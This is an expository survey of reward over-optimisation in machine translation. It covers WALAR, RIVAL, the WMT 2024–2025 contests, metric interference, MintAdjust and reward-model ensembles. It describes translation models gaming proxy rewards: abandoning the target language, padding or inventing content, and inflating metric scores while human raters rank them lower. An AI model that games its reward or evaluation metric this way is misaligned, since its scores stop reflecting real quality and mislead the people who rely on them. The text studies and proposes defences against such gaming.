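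People compared LLaMAX3's translations from before and after training in two translation directions, without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained system in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and found the two equal in 34%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. These results support the claim that WALAR improves translation for less common languages, but they cover only two directions, and Azerbaijani–Portuguese is not among the 1,414 directions.

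WALAR made LLaMAX3 the best general language model in the comparison, but not the best translation system. A simpler alternative is to use NLLB-200-1.3B, the translation model that had collapsed in the experiments of He and colleagues. Without any WALAR training, it scored 24.32 on spBLEU, compared with 19.49 for the trained LLaMAX3. Its MetricX score was also better, at −4.84, and its xCOMET score was almost the same.

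LLaMAX3 gained part of the benefit of GRPO from a simpler method, similar to RAFT, in which the WALAR reward is used to choose the best of 32 translations and the model is trained on it once. This brought LLaMAX3 to 18.82 on spBLEU and 67.27 on xCOMET. GRPO's continued sampling raised the xCOMET score more than the spBLEU score.

### What each check contributes

To separate the effects of the checks, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3 with parts of the reward removed:

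| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

With MetricX alone as the reward, the system almost completely stopped writing in the requested language. Adding the language check fixed that, but spBLEU still ended more than 4 points below its starting value, and the translations remained much longer than the references. Adding word alignment as well brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

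The paper's figures show a slightly higher xCOMET score without word alignment, although its text says the full reward did best on both metrics. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have dropped word alignment, the check that stopped the padding.

The choice of weight for the alignment score shows the same problem. These are averages on the validation set:

| Weight of $F_1$ | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
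|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

MetricX scores are best with no alignment score, and xCOMET scores are best with a weight of 5. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU, and they distrusted the learned metrics after training on one of them. A weight of 5 already gave most of the improvement in spBLEU. They don't explain the sharp drop at 25, but the alignment score is also a proxy reward, and a system may over-optimise it if its weight is large enough. A higher weight also makes the alignment score vary more, which gives it more influence under GRPO, as Ichihara and colleagues showed.

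### How RIVAL's first reward model went out of date

WALAR's checks came from reading bad output and identifying its errors. Retraining the reward model can in principle correct errors that nobody has described. Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, tried this after ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on subtitles.

Their task was to translate transcribed speech from Chinese videos into English. No human translations existed, so GPT-4o produced what the team call strong translations, and Qwen2.5-7B, the system they wanted to improve, produced weak ones. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs with the loss

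$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_w)\right),$$

where $y_s$ is the strong translation, $y_w$ the weak one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss is small when the strong translation scores much higher.

The reward model picked the strong translation in 99.5% of pairs, which Li and colleagues attribute to how uniform the data were. All the strong translations came from GPT-4o and all the weak ones from another model, so the reward model could have reached this accuracy by recognising GPT-4o's style instead of good translation.

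When the team trained Qwen with GRPO on this reward, the reward kept rising and the length of the output looked normal. But Qwen began to add content that was not in the source, and it did worse than a version trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations. GPT-4o's scores showed that the gap between Qwen's output and the strong translations first narrowed and then widened, much like the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

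Li and colleagues blame distribution shift, in which the texts a model has to judge come to differ from those it was trained on. The reward model was trained only on the weak translations that Qwen wrote before its own training, so it never learned to give low scores to the subtitles that Qwen later invented.

### Alternating updates and a BLEU prediction

RIVAL retrains the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the current translation system translates the source texts, and its output becomes the new weak translations. The reward model learns to score these below the strong translations, and the translation system then trains on the updated reward. The design follows generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and another learns to distinguish that data from real examples.

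The team mix weak translations from earlier rounds into the reward model's training data, because a model trained only on the latest output could forget the errors it had learned to penalise. They also drop pairs in which the weak and strong translations are almost the same.

For news and other written text from WMT, Li and colleagues added a second output layer to the reward model that predicts a translation's BLEU score. During the reward model's training, the strong translation is the reference, so its own BLEU score is 1. After training, the model predicts the score from the source and the translation, without a reference. This is meant to keep the system's wording close to that of the strong translations, which leaves fewer ways to raise the preference score with strange output.

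The prediction is rough, with an average error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model was trained to minimise the absolute difference between predicted and actual scores, and 0.93 when it was trained to minimise the squared difference. In one example, the model trained on squared differences predicted 1.94 for the strong translation and 1.91 for the weak one, but the true scores were 1 and 0.64.

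### Better subtitles, then a decline

Only the preference score served as the reward for subtitles. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style:

| System | GPT-4o's average rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Qwen trained to imitate GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.3 |
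| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 66.8 |

The first round is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. Retraining that model once clearly helped in the second round, but in the third, GPT-4o's rating fell while CometKiwi's score kept rising. Accuracy dropped from 3.28 to 3.06. Li and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible translations for a preference score to guide the system reliably.

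GPT-4o is not an independent judge, because it wrote the strong translations and the rating prompt includes them as references. Its near-perfect rating of its own work is therefore unsurprising, and any system that copies its style may benefit. As a check, three people not involved in the study also scored the subtitles, and their average scores were reportedly close to GPT-4o's. This makes the improvement more credible, although people who see the same criteria may share some of GPT-4o's biases.

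On WMT's Chinese–English texts, the team compared RIVAL with and without the BLEU prediction:

| Round | Preference only: BLEU | CometKiwi | With BLEU prediction: BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6 | 68.6 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
| First | 28.3 | 69.9 | 29.5 | 70.2 |
| Second | 27.7 | 71.2 | 32.9 | 72.4 |
| Third | 26.7 | 73.3 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

With the preference score alone, BLEU fell after the first round while CometKiwi rose. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had found different wording with the same meaning. It could equally be mild over-optimisation, and nobody rated these translations to check. With the BLEU prediction added, both scores rose. The training partly targeted BLEU, so the rise in CometKiwi is better evidence of improvement, but CometKiwi ended only 0.3 points higher than without the prediction. For English–Chinese, the difference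 was 0.7 points.

The team have limited evidence that the BLEU prediction makes training more stable. The third-round decline occurred on subtitles, where they did not try the prediction because they had no genuine reference translations. On WMT, CometKiwi scores rose in every round even without the prediction.

Training on Chinese and English also affected other languages. With the BLEU prediction, the CometKiwi score for English–German fell a little further in each round, from 71.5 at the start to 68.7. Imitating the strong translations lowered it more, to 67.9.

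### How far retraining can go

Two retrained reward models are too few to show whether the benefit continues. A four-round simulation by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, gives a better idea, although it concerns chat instructions, not translation. It used a 410-million-parameter language model, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied fresh preferences for 1,000 instructions in each round.

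In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the system had moved about 200 nats from the original. After four rounds, the variants with different ways of combining the preference data kept a positive gold score even that far out. Some over-optimisation remained in all of them, and two choices had a large effect on how much:

- **Which preferences the reward model learns from.** Pooling the data from every round worked best. Using only the latest data, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds, gave lower gold scores.
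- **Where the next round of training starts.** Restarting from the original system was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest system, over-optimisation in one round damaged the next, and in the third and fourth rounds the average gold score never rose above zero.

Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model does not by itself undo what a system has learned from a bad one. Continued training also makes the system's outputs less varied, which leaves fewer good alternatives for the next reward model to reinforce.

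RIVAL's algorithm continues from the latest translation system and reuses only some of the earlier output. Other choices worked better in the simulation. RIVAL's choices may have contributed to the decline on subtitles, but this is a guess because neither study tested restarts on a translation system. RIVAL also ran without a KL penalty.

More rounds of retraining may not solve the problem either. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the output of a system optimised against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to approach a stable model quickly only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the system's output. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different output the best one.

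### Written checks or fresh judgements

WALAR's checks are easy to apply, and a developer can see why a translation lost points, but they cover only errors that someone has already noticed. A wrong year in an otherwise faithful translation would probably pass, because the language and length are right and the wrong year may well align with the correct one. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that COMET's encoder represents different numbers with similar vectors, and BGE-M3 could have the same weakness.

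The checks also suit some texts better than others. Word alignment would probably have caught the invented subtitles in RIVAL's first round, since they matched nothing in the source. But good subtitles often depart from the original wording, and word alignment would also penalise a translation that replaces a joke or idiom with an English equivalent.

Retraining can address errors that nobody has described, provided that a person or model identifies the better translation in each new pair. In the simulation, the gold model did this. RIVAL instead assumes that the strong translation is always better. This is reasonable when a 7-billion-parameter system is compared with GPT-4o, but less so as the system improves. Once some of the system's translations are as good as the strong ones, the reward model learns to penalise good translations. Dropping near-identical pairs prevents this only when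 the two translations are also worded similarly.

Strong translations may not exist for the languages WALAR was designed for. A developer working on English–Kannada can run a language detector and a word aligner on any amount of text, but would need Kannada speakers or a much better translation system to keep a reward model up to date.

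## When the metric also judges: the WMT translation contests

Most teams described so far, including those behind WALAR and RIVAL, tested their own systems and chose the metrics themselves. In WMT's yearly general translation contest, the organisers do both. They collect translations of unseen texts from all entrants, rank them by automatic metrics, and then have people rate the leading ones. But entrants can still guess which metrics the organisers will use, and use those or similar ones for training or selection. The leaders of the automatic rankings in 2024 and 2025 had both done this, and in most languages the human raters placed other systems above them.

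### Tower 70B in 2024

The 2024 contest had 28 participating teams and 11 language pairs. To decide which systems people should rate, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a combined score called AutoRank. It rescales each metric so that the best of $N$ systems gets 1 and the worst gets $N$:

$$1 + (N-1)\,\frac{x_{\text{best}} - x_s}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}},$$

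where $x_s$ is the system's average score on that metric. AutoRank is the mean of these values over two metrics, MetricX-23 with references and a large version of CometKiwi. The organisers picked two metrics with different designs and pre-trained networks in order to limit bias.

Unbabel, the company that publishes the COMET models, entered Tower 70B, a 70-billion-parameter version of its Tower model, and used MBR decoding with COMET to choose its outputs. Tower had an AutoRank of 1.0 in every language pair. The human results were more mixed:

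| Language pair | Tower 70B | Best other system | Tower's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.0 | 3–4 |
| English–Czech | 91.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2 | 2 |
| English–Spanish | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 | 5–9 |
| English–Hindi | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 | 1–4 |
| English–Icelandic | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 | 4 |
| English–Japanese | 89.7 | Online-B, 91.1 | 7 |
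| English–Russian | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 | 3–5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 89.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90.5 | 1–2 |
| English–Chinese | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 | 2–4 |
| English–German (penalty) | 1.9 | GPT-4, 1.6 | 2–9 |
| Japanese–Chinese (penalty) | 1.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.4 | 4–8 |

The scores are ESA ratings from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows, which give MQM penalties. The ranks count the human reference translation as an entry, and a range means the exact rank could not be determined from the ratings.

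Kocmi and colleagues credit Tower with a win in eight language pairs because they count every system in the leading group as a winner. For English–Japanese, Tower counted as a winner despite ranking seventh. It missed the leading group for Spanish, Icelandic and Chinese. Tower was clearly one of the best systems in the contest, so part of its lead on the automatic metrics was real, but it did not deserve first place in every pair.

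The organisers think the likely cause is that they ranked the systems with COMET, the same metric Tower had used to select its translations. AutoRank actually used a related metric, CometKiwi, rather than COMET itself. An average of 1.0 is possible only if MetricX also put Tower at or very near the top, so choosing two dissimilar metrics did not prevent the problem.

AutoRank was much further off for another entry, Charles University's CUNI-GA in English–Czech. CUNI-GA had an AutoRank of 2.3, close to Claude's 2.1, but the raters placed it thirteenth. The rankings alone don't explain the difference.

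### Model judges and Hunyuan in 2025

The 2025 organisers expected the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns about reranking and MBR decoding, and states that entrants had optimised some models for the metrics in AutoRank. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a broader AutoRank with five scores. Three come from the trained metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two come from model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade a translation. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, both using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. The prompt names the target language, which should stop a judge from accepting a fluent translation into the wrong language. The organisers also hoped that the prompt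 would reduce the bias towards reranked output, but some entrants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

They changed the scaling too. In 2024, one very bad system could squeeze all the others together near the top of the scale. The new version first computes

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{25}},$$

where $x_{25}$ is the 25th percentile, so a single very bad system has little effect on the divisor. It averages $z_s$ over the five scores and only then converts the result to a scale from 1 to $N$. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has established that the learned metrics work, AutoRank used only chrF++.

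Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, is a 7-billion-parameter member of the company's Hunyuan family. According to the organisers, its developers trained it by GRPO with two reward signals: the largest version of xCOMET, and the GEMBA prompt run on the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller xCOMET and ran GEMBA on other models, so both training signals had close relatives in the ranking. Hunyuan's AutoRank was 1.0 in 15 of the 16 pairs that people rated. The table compares its human scores with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall according to the raters:

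| Language pair | Hunyuan | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hunyuan's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 | 94.2 | 2–4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
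| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |
| English–Korean (penalty) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1–3 |
| Japanese–Chinese (penalty) | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3–7 |

Hunyuan ranked ahead of Gemini on AutoRank in every language pair except Bhojpuri, where Hunyuan's AutoRank was 11.5. The raters gave Gemini the higher average score in 14 of the 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Hunyuan's training signals may explain why it did worse with the raters. They observed similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking.

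The training doesn't seem to have harmed Hunyuan's translations overall. Hunyuan was the best of the constrained systems (those with at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights), and it beat the much larger GPT-4.1 for Czech, Russian and Chinese. But without human ratings of an earlier version, the contest can't show how much of Hunyuan's quality came from the metric rewards.

The scores behind AutoRank show where the bias lay. These are for English–Czech and English–Egyptian Arabic, with MetricX as a penalty:

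| Pair and system | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech: Hunyuan | 0.658 | 0.639 | 5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Czech: Gemini | 0.633 | 0.574 | 6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech: GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | 6.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Arabic: Hunyuan | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Arabic: Gemini | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
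| Arabic: GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics scored Hunyuan highest in both languages, including MetricX, which the organisers do not list among Hunyuan's training signals. Both judges placed it third for Czech and seventh for Arabic. On this evidence, the judges were less affected than the trained metrics, even though Hunyuan had been trained on the GEMBA prompt.

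The judges also made errors. GPT-4.1 as judge ranked its own Czech translations second, while people ranked them seventh to ninth. Language models' known tendency to favour their own output can't fully explain this, because Command A ranked the same translations first. Both judges gave Hunyuan's Arabic translations about 75 out of 100, while people gave them 3.

The Arabic result probably reflects a fault that predates any optimisation. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that QE metrics would probably miss. Raters gave only 2.0 to AyaExpanse-8B, a general model that the organisers prompted themselves. A system could therefore fail this way without being trained on metrics, though such training may have helped put Hunyuan at the top rather than another system with the same fault.

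Systems that select translations by metric do not always rank lower with human raters than on automatic metrics. In2x, which used MBR decoding, fell from second in the automatic ranking for English–Japanese to between ninth and sixteenth in the human ranking. Algharb used both MBR decoding and QE, yet human raters ranked it first for English–Chinese, above its automatic rank. Some of these human rankings are uncertain. On texts that all raters scored, their scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English–Chinese, so the ratings are much stronger evidence for Hunyuan's large drop in Arabic than for small differences in Chinese.

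### What changed for 2026

A biased AutoRank misleads readers before the human results arrive. In 2025, AutoRank also determined which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair, and any system left out kept its automatic rank as the official result. An entrant with inflated scores could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every entry except obviously broken ones, and that it would not release a preliminary automatic ranking. These changes remove the reward for inflating a score, at least within the contest. But WMT also recommends the 2025 constrained systems as starting points for new entries, and offers a tutorial for one of them, Hunyuan. Systems built on Hunyuan may inherit tendencies it learned from xCOMET, even if their teams use no metric themselves.

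### How interference spreads to other metrics

Pombal and colleagues studied metric interference under controlled conditions. They write an ordinary evaluation as $M(x, h(x), r)$, where $x$ is the source, $h(x)$ the system's translation and $r$ the reference. Interference means that the translation itself depends on a metric:

$$\hat{q} = M(x,\, h(x; M'),\, r),$$

where $M'$ is either the same metric as $M$ or one that shares its faults. They call interference direct if the metric chooses among finished translations, and indirect if it affects the system's parameters through the training data or a reward. Tower's MBR decoding is direct interference and Hunyuan's training is indirect.

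To measure direct interference, they drew 20 English–Chinese translations per source from a 7-billion-parameter Tower model and selected one by MBR decoding:

| Selection | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
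| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET raised scores on COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX but lowered them on BLEURT and chrF. A researcher who checked the result with xCOMET or MetricX would therefore report an improvement, while one who used BLEURT would report a slight decline. For the other three language pairs in the study, selecting with either BLEURT or COMET raised the score on the other.

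People have preferred translations with less word overlap before, so the fall in chrF doesn't prove that these translations got worse. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared the changes segment by segment. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower with the 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they kept the small model and used COMET to select translations, COMET rose and chrF fell in a larger share of segments. Even where chrF didn't change, segments gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a difference of that size between two systems would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

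About 63% of the segments still moved in the same direction on both metrics, so a minority of segments caused most of the disagreement between the system averages. COMET scores shifted in much the same way, though less, when BLEURT was used for selection. The gap between COMET and human scores in the 2024 English–Chinese data was for Tower's contest entry.

Model judges behaved no better as selectors. For Chinese–English, Pombal and colleagues ran MBR decoding with two language models trained to grade text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore:

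| Selection | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Higher is better in every column. Optimising for either judge raised that judge's score considerably and the other judge's slightly, while both COMET and chrF fell. The two kinds of evaluator therefore disagree, and the table can't show which was right because no one rated these translations.

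### Why filtering distorts less than selection

Pombal and colleagues also tested filtering by fine-tuning a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs out of 10 million, chosen either at random or for the highest scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English–Chinese, the system trained on each metric's selection scored best on that same metric, which shows some bias. But filtering improved scores on most metrics, including those that count word overlap. With CometKiwi as the filter, chrF rose from 24.36 to 26.57 and COMET from 76.78 to 79.28.

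They expect direct interference to distort scores more, which is plausible because MBR decoding uses the metric to pick one of 20 candidates for every test sentence. If the metric overrates a candidate, that error can decide the choice and then count again in the evaluation. Filtering happens on the training data, long before the system sees the test sentences. It can pass on a general preference, such as for a certain style, but if the metric happens to overrate one training sentence, that has almost no effect on how the system translates another.

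However, the experiment is not a clean comparison of the two. The filtered systems started from a general model and ordinary data, so they had much more room for real improvement than a specialised translation model, and a large real gain will make the metrics agree. Filtering can also go badly wrong in a way that a developer who checked only xCOMET would miss. For English–German, the xCOMET filter raised xCOMET from 62.3 to 64.9, but lowered COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6.

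### MintAdjust

If a system's COMET score is inflated, one can try to estimate what it would have been without the interference. MintAdjust, the method that Pombal and colleagues propose, does this from other metrics and needs no human ratings. In their main test, on the 2024 contest, it worked as follows for each language pair:

1. They took translations that no metric had selected, namely Tower's greedy output.
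2. They scored each of these with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. They scored every system's contest translations with the four metrics, and used the forest's prediction in place of the real COMET score.
5. They averaged the predictions for each system and ranked the systems.

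Suppose greedy translations with a certain combination of scores on the four metrics average 86 on COMET. If MBR decoding picks a translation with the same four scores because its COMET score is 90, MintAdjust replaces the 90 with about 86.

To see whether this gave a fairer ranking, the team compared Tower with each of its rivals using soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, this is $1 - |p^h - p^m|$, where $p^h$ and $p^m$ are the p-values for one system being better according to people and to the metric. The averages over the 11 language pairs were:

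| Method | Tower against all systems | Tower against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.808 | 0.651 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The strongest systems were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. MetaMetrics-MT learns how to combine metrics from human ratings, here those from the 2023 contest. The AutoRank here follows the organisers' method but combines MintAdjust's four metrics instead of the organisers' two.

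MintAdjust beats AutoRank in both columns, but the comparison with uncorrected COMET is more informative. The correction improved accuracy by only 0.0001 against all systems and by 0.007 against the strongest. For individual translations, MintAdjust ordered 45.5% of pairs correctly against the strongest systems, and COMET ordered 44.6% correctly.

The correction can change very little, as the English–Icelandic results show. The raters placed two of Tower's nine rivals clearly above it. A metric that confidently ranked Tower above all nine would be wrong about those two and score about 7/9, or 0.778. COMET and MintAdjust both scored 0.7781, so MintAdjust evidently still put Tower first. chrF scored higher, at 0.809, and also beat MintAdjust for English–Japanese, by 0.766 to 0.602. But it scored only 0.307 for English–Czech, where people agreed that Tower was the best machine system. One would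 expect this pattern from a metric that rates Tower low regardless of its quality.

The correction is probably weak because the metrics MintAdjust relies on are also inflated. In the English–Chinese experiment, selecting with COMET improved scores on three of the four. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that a varied set of metrics will dilute the bias. The results depended heavily on which metrics they combined. With QE metrics alone, MintAdjust scored 0.820, no better than AutoRank. With only reference-based metrics, and with the forest trained on all the other contest systems, it reached 0.866. AutoRank also improved with reference-based metrics, to 0.834, and this gain was larger than MintAdjust's lead over AutoRank in the main test. The team found the best combination on the same data they used to measure it, so MintAdjust might not reach 0.866 in a new contest.

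The method also requires knowing which metric interfered and having output from systems which that metric did not affect. Tower met both conditions because its developers had disclosed using COMET and could supply its greedy translations. Hunyuan would be harder to correct because its training had changed the model itself and used two signals at once. Unaffected systems may also become rare as more developers filter their data with CometKiwi or build on models trained with xCOMET.

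All the evidence for MintAdjust comes from one affected system in one contest, and its developers work at Unbabel, which also built Tower and COMET. They suggest that organisers could reserve some metrics for evaluation, but point out that this would help only if those metrics did not share faults with the others. They also call for more human ratings of systems that were optimised for a metric, which are the only way to test a correction like theirs.

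## Ensembles of reward models and conservative objectives

MintAdjust corrects inflated scores after the translations exist. Developers can also try to prevent inflation by scoring every output with several reward models and trusting the result less where the models disagree. Suppose five networks learn from the same human ratings but start from different random weights. They will probably give ordinary outputs similar scores, because the ratings include many examples like them. The ratings include few examples like an unusual output, so each network has to extrapolate. If their scores differ widely, some of the scores must be wrong.

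Kovacs and colleagues used an ensemble of existing metrics, combined by average rank, to choose among Gemini's translations. Other researchers, working on chat and summarisation, use ensembles of reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree, which makes the objective conservative. They also use the resulting reward to train a system.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

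$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

The second rule, worst-case optimisation, uses only the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores from their mean. The mean alone is not conservative, since one very high score can still raise it.

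Take the German sentence *Die Brücke ist bis Mai gesperrt* ("The bridge is closed until May") and two translations, with invented scores from five models:

| Candidate | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Variance penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge is closed until May. | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B: The bridge will stay shut from May. | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

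The mean selects B, the mistranslation, because four of the five models overrate it. The minimum selects A. The variance penalty selects B if $\lambda$ is below about 0.51 and A if it is above. But under the minimum, one model's low score can be enough to reject a translation, so B would also have been rejected if it had been the better translation and the fifth model had been wrong.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the models with low scores and pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting reward is

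$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for shifting weight is so large that $\tilde{r}$ is effectively the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so $\tilde{r}$ approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

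For other distributions, the variance penalty can give odd results, because it penalises an unusually high score as much as an unusually low one. If four models score an output 1 and the fifth scores it 6, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the output gets a reward of 0, which is lower than all five scores. The full formula gives 1.22.

Five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the typical error with $k$ models is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ times the true variance. This is 71% for five models, and reducing it to 20% would take 51. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because anything beyond the variance is even harder to estimate.

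### Five reward models against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The system had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Most ensembles had five proxies of 44 million parameters each, all trained on the same comparisons from 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments, the team reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

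The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, but using the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy.

The 75% sounds larger than the difference in individual answers. When the team compared the chosen answers prompt by prompt, the gold model preferred the ensemble's choice to a single model's in about 58% of cases. These are the win rates over single models with noisy labels and $\lambda = 0.5$:

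| Method | Parameters per reward model | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For best-of-$n$, averaging alone brings most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest models the mean does no better than a single reward model. This is probably because training can move a system towards outputs on which the models disagree, whereas best-of-$n$ only selects from outputs the system already produces. Coste and colleagues found that when they trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty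 of $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by about 20%.

The conservative rules did not stop over-optimisation in reinforcement learning by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss in the gold score, and training stayed stable when run for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times stronger, which lowered the gold score. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty improved true quality no more than early stopping did. The penalty seems more useful with an ensemble, perhaps because a weak one is enough once the ensemble has removed most of the gain from straying from the initial policy.

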